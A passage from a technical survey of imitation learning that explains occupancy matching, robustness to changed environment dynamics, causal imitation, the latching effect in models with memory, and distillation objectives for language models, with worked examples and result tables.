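M(s, a, s′) ≈ [F(s, a, z) · B(s′)] · ρ_data(s′)

where F and B are neural networks that output lists of numbers, the dot between them multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ρ_data is the distribution of states in the exploration data. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) noted that the original version had worked only on toy problems and fairly simple movement tasks. Researchers have since extended the approach to humanoid robots, according to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026).

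Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, used such models to compare several kinds of imitation. The policies on offer are the same each time, and only the rule for choosing z differs:

- **Cloning** picks the policy that gives the expert's actions the highest probability.
- **Reward-based imitation** treats the expert's states as rewarding and picks the policy that is best for that reward.
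- **Visit matching** picks the policy whose predicted future visits, from each state in the demonstration, are closest to what the expert did next.
- **Goal-based imitation** changes z at every step, always aiming for the state ten steps ahead in the demonstration.

The table shows each method's scores on three simulated robots as a percentage of the expert's score, calculated from the paper's results for each task. Every method had a single demonstration. The first two rows are ordinary offline methods, which learned each task from scratch.

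| Method | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 6 | 28 | 28 |
| Distribution matching (DemoDICE) | 29 | 15 | 16 |
| Pretrained model, cloning | 67 | 44 | 76 |
| Pretrained model, reward-based | 66 | 61 | 77 |
| Pretrained model, visit matching | 66 | 49 | 57 |
| Pretrained model, goal-based | 68 | 61 | 79 |

Pretraining made far more difference than the choice of imitation principle. It raised cloning on the Walker from 6% to 67% because the agent no longer had to learn to walk from the demonstration, which was needed only to identify which of the available behaviours the expert was using. The chosen policy had already learned to act in states the demonstration never reached. Visit matching had no general advantage over cloning, and it did much worse in a fourth environment, a maze.

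The pretrained models gained little from more demonstrations because the family of policies limited their performance. Ordinary cloning improved steadily, and with 100 demonstrations it slightly outperformed the pretrained models given only one demonstration.

Pirotta and colleagues also varied the starting states. They recorded new demonstrations in which the robots were walking or running from the first step, then tested the learners from the original random positions, which could include lying on the floor. In the maze, the demonstrations began in a different room from the tests. The learners therefore had no example of how to get from their starting position to the expert's behaviour.

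Cloning and visit matching lost the most, reward-based imitation was almost unaffected, and goal-based imitation also held up well. The pretrained methods' losses ranged from 2% to 22%. This is evidence against the idea that matching state distributions makes a learner robust to new starting positions. A plausible explanation is that this kind of visit matching compares futures only from states in the demonstration, so it has no information about the floor. A reward for reaching the expert's states still applies there, and the pretrained model already has a policy for earning it.

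This version of visit matching is stricter than ordinary occupancy matching because it compares future visits separately from each state. Suppose the states form a ring, the expert always moves one place clockwise, and runs start anywhere with equal probability. Averaged over all starts, the expert and a learner that never moves both visit every state equally often. From any single state, however, the motionless learner's future contains only that state, while the expert's includes others. In the experiments, pooling the future visits from all the states in the demonstration before comparing them lowered the scores.

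This stricter target brings occupancy matching close to policy-effect matching, because the learner's behaviour from each point must lead where the expert's would. Pirotta and colleagues prove that cloning also limits the error on this target. Averaged over the expert's long-run states, the KL divergence between the learner's and expert's normalised successor measures is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average KL divergence between their action distributions. With γ = 0.98, an average action divergence of 0.001 per decision limits the average successor-measure divergence to at most 0.05.

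The last experiment used an expert that no policy could copy exactly. Each demonstration was a sequence of ten yoga poses, each held for 100 steps, with instant jumps between poses. Pirotta and colleagues tested only goal-based methods, because the others learn one fixed policy and the expert's target keeps changing. The pretrained model earned about half as much reward as policies trained separately for each pose, and it produced its own transitions between poses. But goal-based imitation can follow only one demonstration at a time, and it leaves no policy to use after the demonstration ends.

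## Changes in the environment after the demonstrations

A robot on a row of numbered cells has to hold its position on cell 0. At each step it can stay put or move one or two cells left or right. The expert demonstrates in still air, so every recorded step contains the same state-action pair, (cell 0, stay). Then a steady wind starts to push the robot one cell to the right per step.

In still air, behaviour cloning and occupancy matching both score perfectly by staying on cell 0. If either policy is frozen and used in the wind, it still tries to stay, and the wind pushes the robot to cell 1 on the first step. Where the robot goes next depends on what the policy does in cells that the recordings don't include. If it tries to stay in those cells too, the robot is on cell 10 after ten steps. If practice in still air taught it to move one cell left from cell 1, that move and the wind cancel out,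 and the robot remains on cell 1 for good.

A learner that can practise in the wind and matches only the expert's states will learn to move one cell left at every step. This keeps it on cell 0, so its states match the expert's perfectly, although the expert never took that action. A learner that matches states and actions together has to choose to stay while on cell 0, which it can do at most every second step because the wind then pushes it to cell 1. Measured by total variation, its best policy is to alternate between staying on cell 0 and moving two cells left against the wind to return from cell 1. That policy's occupancy is 0.5 away from the expert's. The policy that holds position is 1 away, the maximum, because none of its state-action pairs appear in the recordings. State-action matching therefore ranks it below a policy that spends half its time on the wrong cell.

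Cloning does not improve with practice because its data stay the same. DAgger could collect new labels, but they help only if the expert accounts for the wind. A human expert would presumably give the label "left", while a program that applies the still-air rule would still give "stay".

Matching recorded positions can also be the wrong goal. Suppose the recordings show the robot driving from cell 0 to a charger on cell 5, and someone later moves the charger to cell −5. A learner that matches recorded positions still drives to cell 5, and practice in the new layout only makes it better at getting there. A policy that follows the rule "approach the charger" succeeds. But the recordings fit "drive to cell 5" just as well, so both rules have the same cloning loss. The designer can fix this by describing the state as the distance to the charger and the actions as "towards" and "away". Cloning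 and occupancy matching would then both learn to approach the charger.

In the wind, the learner should keep the same positions and change its actions, whereas with the moved charger it should follow the same rule and end up in different positions. Recordings from a single environment don't show which of these applies, so that information has to come from somewhere else.

### Matching states without the expert's actions

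One option is for the designer to decide that only the states matter. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, do this with SMODICE, the offline method that reweights a larger set of recordings and then clones them. The learner aims to minimise KL(ρ_L(s) ‖ ρ_E(s)), the divergence between the two state distributions. It can't calculate this without running its policy, so SMODICE uses an upper bound:

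KL(ρ_L(s) ‖ ρ_E(s)) ≤ (average over ρ_L of log[ρ_data(s) / ρ_E(s)]) + KL(ρ_L(s, a) ‖ ρ_data(s, a))

The first term is low if the learner visits states that are more common in the expert's recordings than in the larger dataset. The second term keeps the learner close to the states and actions in the larger dataset. Neither term uses the expert's actions. The learner's actions come from the larger dataset, so that dataset must show what those actions do under the learner's dynamics. In the wind example, recordings of the robot moving at random in the wind would include some steps where it took the left action in cell 0 and stayed there, and SMODICE would give those steps a high weight.

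Ma and colleagues illustrate this in a grid where the expert can move diagonally but the learner can only move horizontally or vertically. The learner therefore cannot copy the expert's actions or match its states exactly. If the expert makes three diagonal moves, the learner needs six and must pass through three cells the expert never entered. Strictly, KL(learner‖expert) is infinite for every route, so a practical version has to give those cells a large but finite penalty. With data from a random agent, SMODICE found a policy with the smallest achievable divergence from the expert's states.

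Three more tests on simulated robots each used a single demonstration from an expert whose body differed from the learner's. In the first, the expert was a running robot with half the usual torso length. In the second, it was a four-legged robot with shortened front legs. In the third, the expert was a point moving through a maze and the learner was the four-legged robot, so the discriminator compared only their positions on the floor. SMODICE was the only method to make any progress with the short-bodied expert. It learned to control the normal four-legged robot as well as an expert could, and in the maze its performance dropped the least when the expert changed.

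This is weaker evidence for matching states than it may seem, because both competing methods also matched states without actions. The test therefore doesn't show what leaving out the actions achieved. One of the methods, ORIL, used the same discriminator as SMODICE. Ma and colleagues think SMODICE did better because of the term that keeps the learner close to its data. For the two tests outside the maze, that data included up to 200 runs by an expert with the learner's own body. SMODICE mostly had to pick out good behaviour from among about a million random steps, which is easier than working out how a different body should move.

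The target can also leave out the expert's route. Ma and colleagues show that a set of successful end states, such as a microwave with its door in the right position, can serve as the occupancy measure of an imaginary expert that teleports straight to success. The learner can then take any route that its data support. This would be useful when the layout has changed but the end state is still right, though they tested it only in unchanged environments.

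### One policy for several environments

Expert demonstrations from more than one environment are another source of information. In *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) give the learner recordings from a different expert in each of several simulated environments and let it practise in all of them. For example, one expert controls a robot at half the normal gravity and another at one and a half times normal gravity. The learner has to produce one policy that works at every gravity in between, with no measurement of the gravity.

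Chae and colleagues argue that ordinary occupancy matching loses its justification here. In a single environment, only one memoryless policy fits a given occupancy measure. A learner that divides its time equally among N environments has the pooled occupancy

ρ(s, a) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ρⁱ(s, a)

where ρⁱ is its occupancy in environment i. They write down the Bellman flow constraint for this average. With |S| states and |A| actions, it gives |S| · |A| equations for N · |S| · |A| unknown frequencies. Such a system has infinitely many solutions, so they conclude that the same policy could correspond to many pooled occupancies, and that matching the pooled occupancy might not recover the policy.

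This argument looks weak, because each environment has its own flow constraint, and together these constraints supply the missing equations. The policy also uses the same action probabilities in every environment, so the pooled occupancy is π(a | s) times the average frequency of s across the environments. Dividing the pooled occupancy by its total for s recovers the policy, as it does in one environment.

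The main problem is that the experts take different actions in the same position. Suppose the recordings come from one expert in still air and one in the wind. Both are always on cell 0, where the first stays and the second moves left. Dividing the pooled state-action occupancy by the pooled state occupancy gives a policy that stays or moves left with equal probability, so the robot leaves cell 0 half the time in either environment. No policy that depends only on position can keep the robot on cell 0 in both.

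The method that Chae and colleagues propose, RIME (robust imitation learning with multiple perturbed environments), starts from an objective that compares action probabilities state by state:

minimise over π: the average, over the learner's states in all environments, of Σⱼ λⱼ(s) · D(π(· | s), π_Eʲ(· | s))

Here π_Eʲ is the policy of expert j, D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the weights λⱼ(s), which sum to 1, set how much each expert counts in state s. Like DAgger, this objective compares actions in states that the learner reaches, so it belongs with policy-effect matching. But it needs the experts' action probabilities in those states, and the learner has only recorded demonstrations.

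Chae and colleagues first tried training a substitute for each expert from that expert's recordings. In a trial with one environment and ten training runs, most learners either did almost as well as the substitute or failed completely. The failures seem to have occurred because the substitute gave bad actions in states it had not been trained on. They then went back to the recorded state-action pairs and weighted each pair by the learner's frequency of the state divided by the expert's, a ratio like the one that DICE methods estimate. Estimating this ratio made almost no difference on most tasks, so the final algorithm sets it to 1.

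Without the ratio, the discriminator Dᵢⱼ only learns to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs in environment i from the recorded pairs of expert j, exactly as in GAIL. So in practice, RIME also trains on samples from occupancy measures.

The closest baseline, OMME (occupancy measure matching in multiple environments), uses the same discriminators and differs only in how it combines them. Write rᵢⱼ = −log(1 − Dᵢⱼ) for the reward that a pair earns for resembling expert j. The policies then maximise

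RIME: Σᵢ average over ρ_Lⁱ of [minⱼ rᵢⱼ(s, a)]

OMME: Σᵢ minⱼ [average over ρ_Lⁱ of rᵢⱼ(s, a)]

Chae and colleagues use costs instead of rewards, so they take a maximum over experts rather than a minimum. RIME takes it inside the average, and OMME takes it outside. The order matters when a policy resembles different experts in different states. The table gives the rewards from two experts in two equally common states.

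| Behaviour | First state | Second state | OMME score | RIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a different expert in each state | 1.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Compromises in both states | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The policy that switches between experts scores higher under OMME because each expert's average is 0.7. The compromise scores higher under RIME, which counts only the less satisfied expert in each state.

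The experiments used four simulated robots, with 50 demonstrations from each expert. The next table shows results after training on demonstrations from experts at 50% and 150% of normal gravity. The first number is the average total reward over test gravities from 50% to 150% in steps of 5 percentage points, and the number in brackets is the result at the worst of those gravities. The GAIL version uses one discriminator for the pooled data from both environments.

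| Robot | RIME | OMME | GAIL, pooled | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,887 (2,332) | 2,020 (1,354) | 1,798 (959) | 1,130 (649) |
| Walker2d | 4,577 (4,261) | 4,467 (3,869) | 3,287 (1,257) | 971 (313) |
| HalfCheetah | 4,269 (3,712) | 3,854 (3,353) | 3,689 (2,998) | 1,300 (−18) |
| Ant | 4,402 (3,910) | 3,788 (2,715) | 3,614 (2,857) | 2,334 (1,989) |

Cloning did by far the worst, but it was also the only method without practice in the two environments. It probably also did worse because it had to fit two experts who act differently in similar states.

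RIME's lead over the other adversarial methods was less consistent. It beat OMME by 43% on Hopper but by only 2% on Walker2d. When the mass changed instead of the gravity, it beat OMME by about 1% on Ant. RIME scored slightly lower than another method in two Walker2d tests. With experts at 50%, 100% and 150% of normal mass, RIME averaged 4,753 and pooled GAIL averaged 4,824. When gravity and mass both varied, RIME averaged 4,463 and OMME averaged 4,489. A version of RIME whose discriminators shared weights scored 4,646 in that second test, so margins this small may depend on implementation details.

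RIME still had the better worst-case score in both of those Walker2d tests, by about 600 and 800 points. This fits its objective, which penalises a poor match with any expert in any state. The experiments therefore support that way of combining experts, but they provide little evidence for or against matching policies instead of occupancies, because RIME and OMME learn from the same occupancy samples.

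Practice in the changed environments also mattered. In another test, the learner had recordings from three experts but practised only at normal gravity or mass. It performed better than a learner with one expert, but still did much worse when the dynamics differed from normal.

The wind example suggests that leaving out the actions should help when the dynamics differ. Chae and colleagues also ran RIME on recordings without actions, comparing pairs of successive states. Of the six combinations of robot and change where this version worked at all, it did better than the version with actions in two and worse in four. On Walker2d, leaving out the actions lowered the score from 4,577 to 3,768 when gravity varied, but raised it from 4,597 to 4,757 when mass varied. On Ant, every method without actions failed. However, this test favors including actions more than the wind example does, because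 each expert's actions suited the environment that produced them.

### Frozen policies in altered scenes

The moved charger is closer to the tests in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020). A small robot with a gripper drives around a flat square, where it has to push coloured blocks into a corner, sort them or park in a marked region. All the demonstrations of a task start from one fixed arrangement. The learner trains on ten demonstrations, and GAIL also practises in that arrangement. The frozen policy then runs in versions of the task that each change one thing.

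Scores run from 0 for doing nothing to 1 for a perfect result. The table shows averages over the tasks, with five training runs for each. The rows for changed dynamics and for all changes together are averages of the published scores for each task.

| Test | Behaviour cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated arrangement | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Objects shifted slightly | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| New friction and motor strength | 0.61 | 0.70 |
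| New shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| New colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| New layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| All changes together | 0.19 | 0.19 |

GAIL performed better than the other method on the demonstrated arrangement and after most of the changes, but it was worse with new colours and no better when everything changed. Neither method performed well with new layouts. In one task, the robot drove forwards in a similar arc wherever it started.

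The new dynamics did very little harm. The changes to friction and motor strength were subtle, and the robot received new images eight times a second, so it could correct a movement that fell short. A steady push that the policy has never had to resist, like the wind in the earlier example, is a much harder test.

In the parking task, which is almost the same problem as the moved charger, the camera view affected scores on new layouts more than the training objective did. GAIL scored 0.71 with a view centred on the robot and 0.08 with a fixed view of the whole square. Cloning scored 0.48 and 0.09. With the robot-centred view, policies tended to turn until the marked region was straight ahead and then drive forwards. This is easy to learn from that view because a target straight ahead looks much the same wherever it is.

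New colours reversed the result for GAIL, which scored 0.40 with the robot-centred view and 0.95 with the fixed view in the same task. This is probably because the fixed-view policy had learned to drive to a particular place regardless of the region's colour, whereas the robot-centred policy had to recognise the region first. Cloning did about equally well on new colours with either view. Across all the tasks, GAIL's average on new colours rose to 0.39 with the fixed view, close to cloning's 0.42.

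A difference in how the methods were trained may also have affected the colour results. Toyer and colleagues trained the cloned policies on images with small random shifts, rotations, noise and changes in colour. They made the same changes to the images for GAIL's discriminator but not for its policy, because changing the policy's images made training unstable. Without any of these changes, cloning's score on new colours fell from 0.39 to 0.33, still above GAIL's 0.27. GAIL depended on the changes much more, and its score on the demonstrated arrangement fell from 0.72 to 0.44 without them.

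These results date from 2020 and come from small networks that learned their visual features from ten demonstrations per task. Policies that start from large pretrained vision models may handle new colours much better. The problem of memorised positions seems likely to last longer, because better vision doesn't help a learner determine whether the expert was heading for the region or for that spot on the floor.

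### Separating causes from coincidences

Recordings from several environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity if the irrelevant details change between them. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, assume that every observation combines two parts. The expert responds only to the first, such as the shape of the road. The second, such as the scenery, may happen to correlate with certain actions. Their method trains one network to represent what the environments have in common and others to represent what is specific to each. It penalises statistical dependence between the two representations and bases the policy on the shared one.

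Cloning on the shared description could still lead the learner into unfamiliar states, so Bica and colleagues add a term that penalises actions whose predicted next state looks unlike the expert's states. The method combines a cloned policy with partial state matching and requires no interaction with any environment.

The approach allows the irrelevant part of the state to follow different dynamics in each environment, but the relevant part must respond to actions in the same way everywhere. For example, the weather behind a road can change, but wind that pushes the robot would violate this assumption because it changes what the "stay" action does. The training environments must also differ in their irrelevant details so that the method can compare them, which MAGICAL's single starting arrangement wouldn't allow.

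The problem is harder when the learner can't observe everything the expert responds to. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) studies an expert whose action depends on the current state and on a hidden condition from one step earlier that the learner can measure only noisily. Road grip is one of its examples. Suppose a driver approaching a bend brakes if the road is wet and coasts if it is dry, and the recordings include the car's speed and the output of an unreliable slip sensor. Roads are wet on 60% of all steps but on only 20% of the steps when the car is moving fast, because drivers slow down in the rain.

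A cloned policy that uses only speed, and picks the commoner action, learns to coast at high speed, since drivers in the recordings braked on only 20% of the fast steps. But the high speed did not cause them to coast. Bo and Ghassami instead ask what the expert would do if someone set the speed to high and left everything else alone:

Pr(action a if the state were s) = Σᵤ Pr(u) · Pr(expert takes a in state s, given hidden condition u)

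The sum weights each hidden condition by its overall frequency, which here gives a 0.6 probability of braking. The policy picks the more likely action, so it brakes.

Which policy is better depends on the conditions. In the original conditions, coasting matches the driver's action on 80% of the fast steps and braking on 20%. If the cars later keep up their speed in the rain, 60% of the fast steps are wet, so coasting matches on 40% and braking on 60%. When conditions don't change, no policy that uses only speed can match the driver more often than cloning does, so the causal policy can do better only after a shift.

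Adding the slip sensor to the cloned policy's inputs would help in the original conditions, but a new sensor with different errors could then mislead it. The causal policy uses the sensor only in training, to find out how often the driver would brake. This works because the recordings contain two separate clues about the hidden condition, the sensor reading and the previous state. Suppose the fast steps in the recordings look like this:

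| Speed one step earlier | Sensor reads "slipping" | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 26% | 10% |
| Slow | 50% | 50% |

The learner looks for one number for each reading, h₁ for "slipping" and h₂ for "gripping", so that their average equals the braking rate in both rows:

0.26 · h₁ + 0.74 · h₂ = 0.10

0.50 · h₁ + 0.50 · h₂ = 0.50

The solution is h₁ = 4/3 and h₂ = −1/3. These are weights, so they don't have to lie between 0 and 1. Over all the recordings, including the slow steps, the sensor reads "slipping" 56% of the time. The estimate is therefore 0.56 · 4/3 − 0.44 · 1/3 = 0.60, which is correct even though the learner is given neither the road condition nor the sensor's accuracy.

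The calculation fails if the previous speed carries no information about the road, because the two equations are then the same. It also requires the sensor reading to depend only on the hidden condition, and the previous state to affect the driver's action only through the current state and that condition. Even a perfect estimate can become out of date. For example, if only 30% of steps in the new environment are wet, the best policy by this standard is to coast. The method still works with new sensors and new dynamics as long as the overall mix of hidden conditions stays about the same.

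Bo and Ghassami compared their method, CausIL, with the two kinds of cloning on simulated data and on hourly records from intensive-care patients. The hidden condition in the patient records was the blood lactate level, which laboratories often report late. The records did not include treatment decisions, so they simulated an expert who chose among three levels of support. CausIL had a lower and more stable error than cloning when the test patients had longer stays and more high lactate readings, and when the measurement errors changed. Having more high readings changes the mix of hidden conditions, and the theory guarantees success under that change only if it is fairly small.

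These tests measured agreement with the expert one decision at a time. The learner's choices never affected what happened next, so the results don't show whether its errors would build up over a run. The comparison also didn't include an occupancy-matching method.

### Cancelling the change while the policy runs

The methods so far are meant to produce a policy that works in the new environment, but another option is to make the new environment behave like the old one. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) combines a frozen policy with an adaptive controller. The controller uses a model of the original dynamics to predict the next state, compares the prediction with what happens, and adjusts the commands to cancel the difference.

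Without wind, the car's distance from the lane centre follows xₜ₊₁ = 1.5·xₜ + uₜ. If a wind pushes the car 1 cm sideways at each step, it settles 2 cm from the centre under the expert's rule, u = −x. If an added controller also subtracts the last push it measured, the car is 1 cm off after the first step, 0.5 cm after the second and 0.25 cm after the third, and it continues to approach the centre. The actual controller filters its estimate of the push, so its correction builds up more gradually.

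The controller doesn't make up for a bad policy. If the learned policy never steers, the controller still cancels the wind, but the first push leaves the car 1 cm off and that error keeps growing. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan therefore use Taylor series imitation, which copies the expert's derivatives as well as its actions, to handle the learner's own errors, and the adaptive controller to handle the environment.

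Earlier work on this controller guarantees that, under certain conditions, the distribution of states at each moment stays within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the distribution without the disturbance. This also limits the change in how often the system visits each state over the whole run. A method that copies only actions and their derivatives can therefore have a guarantee about the states it visits without matching occupancy. However, the conditions are demanding because the designer needs a good model of the original dynamics, and the learned policy must be stable enough to bring nearby paths together. In the setting studied, unknown forces must also act through the same channels as the commands, so that some command can cancel them.

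Because the controller leaves an error of up to about ρ, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan also change the training. The learner has to match the expert's actions and derivatives under the worst distribution of states within a set distance of the demonstrated path. The recordings have no expert actions for those states, so the learner estimates them from the nearest demonstrated state x:

π_E(y) ≈ π_E(x) + π_E′(x) · (y − x)

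A further term penalises actions that could take the system into an unsafe region. For straight boundaries, it requires the predicted next state to keep a distance of at least

ρ / √(δ / m)

from each one, where m is the number of boundaries and δ is the accepted risk. With two boundaries, a risk of 10% and ρ = 2 cm, the margin is about 9 cm. The learner may depart from the expert to keep this distance. That makes sense if the expert flew close to a boundary on a calm day, but the designer has to say where the boundaries are.

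The test used a simulated drone that had learned from ten demonstrations to fly in a circle that just touched the edges of the unsafe region. The ordinary Taylor-series policy followed the circle well in calm conditions but drifted away from it under varying disturbances. Adding the controller kept the drone closer to the circle. The drone entered the unsafe region in all three cases. With the new training terms as well, it followed the circle until it neared a boundary, then cut inside the circle.

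The experiment covers one task, and its results are plotted paths with no measured error rates. The researchers also chose ρ by hand, since calculating it requires the final policy, whose training already depends on ρ. They did not compare the drone with one trained in the wind, so the experiment doesn't show whether cancelling a disturbance works better than retraining for it.

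## Learners that condition on their own past output

A policy with memory takes earlier actions as input. In the training data the expert chose those actions, but when the policy runs it chooses them itself, so the same history can support different conclusions. This matters most when the expert knew something the learner can't observe, because the expert's actions then contain information about it that the learner's don't. Language models are the most familiar example, since each word they write becomes part of the input for the next.

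### How a learner gets stuck on its first guess

Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B. Before each run, a coin flip decides which button is correct for the whole run. The expert knows the result and presses the correct button 95% of the time. After each press, a light turns green for correct or red for wrong, but it shows the wrong colour 20% of the time. The learner sees the presses and the light, but not the result of the coin flip.

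*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) uses a version with more buttons to explain the *latching effect*, in which a learner with memory keeps repeating its own past actions. Suppose the learner guesses, presses A and sees a red light. Because the guess was random, only the light is evidence. It favours B by 0.8 to 0.2, so B is correct with probability 80%.

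A cloned policy reaches the opposite conclusion. In its training data an expert made every press, and an expert presses A 19 times as often when A is correct as when B is. The cloned policy applies this to its own random guess and gets odds of 19 to 4 in favour of A, a probability of 83%. In general, with c for the hidden context, the two calculations are

correct: Pr(c | history) ∝ Pr(c) · Πᵢ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

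cloned: Pr(c | history) ∝ Pr(c) · Πᵢ π_E(aᵢ | sᵢ, c) · P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c)

where the next state includes the colour of the light. Each learner then acts as the expert would, averaged over the contexts with these probabilities. After one red light, the cloned policy presses A again with probability 0.79, while a learner that uses the correct formula does so with probability 0.23.

The cloned policy's error grows with more evidence. If it presses A five times and the light is red four times, the correct odds are 64 to 1 for B, but the policy's odds are about 39,000 to 1 for A. Each press of A raises its odds for A, whatever the light shows. If it always pressed the button with the higher odds, it would repeat its first choice forever and be right in half of all runs.

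A policy that samples its actions will sometimes press the other button, which gives it a chance to escape. Its own presses and the light shift its beliefs in different directions, and in the long run its beliefs follow the more reliable source. With an expert who errs 5% of the time, the policy can get stuck permanently if the light errs 6% of the time, but not if it errs 4% of the time. Swamy and colleagues found similarly sharp transitions with five buttons and runs of 2,000 steps. A less accurate expert is easier to copy in this respect, because the policy then treats each press as weaker evidence.

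The cloned policy predicts the expert perfectly here, but the chain rule for sequence distributions doesn't guarantee that it will produce the same sequences. That would require the environment to respond to a given history in the same way whether the expert or the learner produced it. The light is green 77% of the time after the expert's first press and 50% of the time after the learner's.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) models the link between successive actions as the effect of a hidden variable, even in problems where no information has been withheld from the learner. This description also fits the car that braked because it had just braked.

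### What lets a learner with memory recover

Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner with memory can match the expert's average reward per step in long runs if it trains on its own histories. They assume that the history eventually reveals the context, which it can't do if the light is right only half the time. They also assume that early mistakes are correctable and that the learner can represent a policy whose mismatch with the expert shrinks to zero as the history grows.

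Let εₜ be the mismatch at step t and ε_late the mismatch that remains late in a run. In the limit of long runs, the imitation gap divided by T is at most

- ε_late for reward matching, as in GAIL
- μ · ε_late for on-policy value matching, as in DAgger
- ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + … for off-policy value matching, as in behaviour cloning

Early mistakes eventually stop mattering in the first two bounds, but the last bound adds up every mistake. This is necessary in environments like CLIFF, where one wrong step is permanent. A learner that steps over the edge at step t with probability 1/(t + 1) becomes less likely to make a mistake over time, but its chance of not having fallen after 100 steps is 1/101. DAgger's bound doesn't help in CLIFF either, because μ grows with the length of the run.

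These guarantees group GAIL with DAgger, even though GAIL matches occupancies and DAgger matches actions. When contexts are hidden, whether the learner trains on its own histories therefore matters more than which of the two it matches.

The robot experiments tested only cloning and DAgger. A simulated running robot had to match a target speed that changed between runs. The expert was given the target speed, while the learner was told only whether it was currently too slow or too fast. For a four-legged robot, the target speed was hidden until step 200. Each method started with 25 demonstrations and was tested in two versions, one that used only the current state and one with memory of the last five steps. Memory made the cloned policies worse on both robots. DAgger had no such sharp decline, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with memory than without it. This agrees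 with the theory, though DAgger also received expert labels for roughly 200 extra runs.

Some driving researchers have tried to prevent latching without interaction. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes one method that hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples and another that penalises the policy for retaining information about past actions. But the learner may need its history to work out the context. In the button problem, a policy that can't remember which button it pressed can't learn anything from the light.

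### Text, where the prefix is the state

When a language model writes, the action is the next *token*, a word or part of one. The state is the *prefix*, meaning the prompt and everything written so far, and the dynamics simply add the token to the end. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given prefix. Cundy and Ermon (2023), in *SequenceMatch*, use this to write the discounted occupancy measure as

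ρ(prefix, token) = (1 − γ) · γᵏ · Pr(prefix followed by token)

where k is the number of tokens in the prefix. The occupancy measure therefore gives the probability of every partial text, and so determines the sequence law. The expert who flips one coin and repeats the result no longer has the same occupancy measure as a learner who flips a coin every time, because the expert never writes B after the prefix A.

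Occupancy matching, sequence matching and cloning then all have the same exact solution. One version of the objective is the same too. With π_T for the source of the text and π_S for the learner (the "teacher" and "student"),

KL(ρ_T ‖ ρ_S) = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · E_teacher [ KL(π_T(· | prefix) ‖ π_S(· | prefix)) ]

which is ordinary supervised training with less weight on later tokens.

Hidden context is also less of a problem in pure writing. Without access to the author's knowledge of who the murderer is, a model can still write a consistent detective story if it picks a suspect at random and then treats that choice as settled. Latching is the right behaviour here because nothing outside the text can contradict the model's choice.

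That changes when the model calls a tool or talks to a user, because the tool's or user's reply depends on facts the model may not know. A programmer who opens a file usually knows that the file exists. A model trained to imitate such programmers can guess a file name and then treat its own guess as evidence that the file exists.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) documents a related failure: small language models repeat a tool call that has just failed. In six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, 71% to 91% of the measured effect came simply from the failed call being in the context. This suggests copying more than a mistaken inference about hidden facts, and larger models may well copy less.

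### Direction and prefixes

When the student can't match the teacher exactly, the designer must choose which direction of the KL divergence to measure at each token, and whether to average it over prefixes written by the teacher or by the student.

| Divergence at each token | Teacher's prefixes | Student's prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| KL(teacher‖student) | Fine-tuning on teacher text. Adds up to KL(teacher‖student) over whole texts | Adds up to neither |
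| KL(student‖teacher) | Adds up to neither | The usual on-policy distillation. Adds up to KL(student‖teacher) over whole texts |

Supervised fine-tuning belongs in the top left because each token the teacher wrote is a sample from the teacher's distribution, as *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) explains. The student can estimate the divergence from these samples, up to a constant that training can't change.

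In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes a text, the teacher gives its next-token probabilities at every point in that text, and the student moves its probabilities towards them. This is essentially DAgger with a language model as the expert, which removes DAgger's main drawback. Developers use it to combine several specialised models into one, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026).

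Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that the bottom-right entry holds only for the value of the objective. Training treats the student's texts as fixed, so, like DAgger, it does not reward the student for steering towards easier prefixes.

### SequenceMatch

SequenceMatch was an early attempt to bring occupancy matching to language models. Models of the time often fell into repetition or nonsense. To penalise such text directly, Cundy and Ermon used a χ² divergence that compares the data with an equal mixture of data and model text:

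½ · Σ (ρ_data − ρ_model)² / (ρ_data + ρ_model)

A prefix that only the model writes adds half its occupancy to this sum.

The method needs no separate discriminator, because it treats the model's *logits*, the raw scores behind its next-token probabilities, as action values. The implied reward for a token is

r = logit(token | prefix) − γ · V(longer prefix)

where V is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Roughly speaking, training raises r on the dataset's text and lowers it on the model's own.

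Penalising a bad prefix doesn't help much if the prefix has no good continuation, so the model can also use a backspace that deletes the last token. Cundy and Ermon taught the model to use it by inserting random tokens into the training texts, each followed by a backspace. Once tokens can be deleted, a prefix no longer records everything the model did.

The experiments used Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, fine-tuned on web pages. MAUVE, which has a maximum of 1, measures how closely generated text resembles the data. Lower perplexity means better next-token prediction.

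| Training | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.85 | 6.99 |
| Log loss, with backspace | 0.84 | 7.02 |
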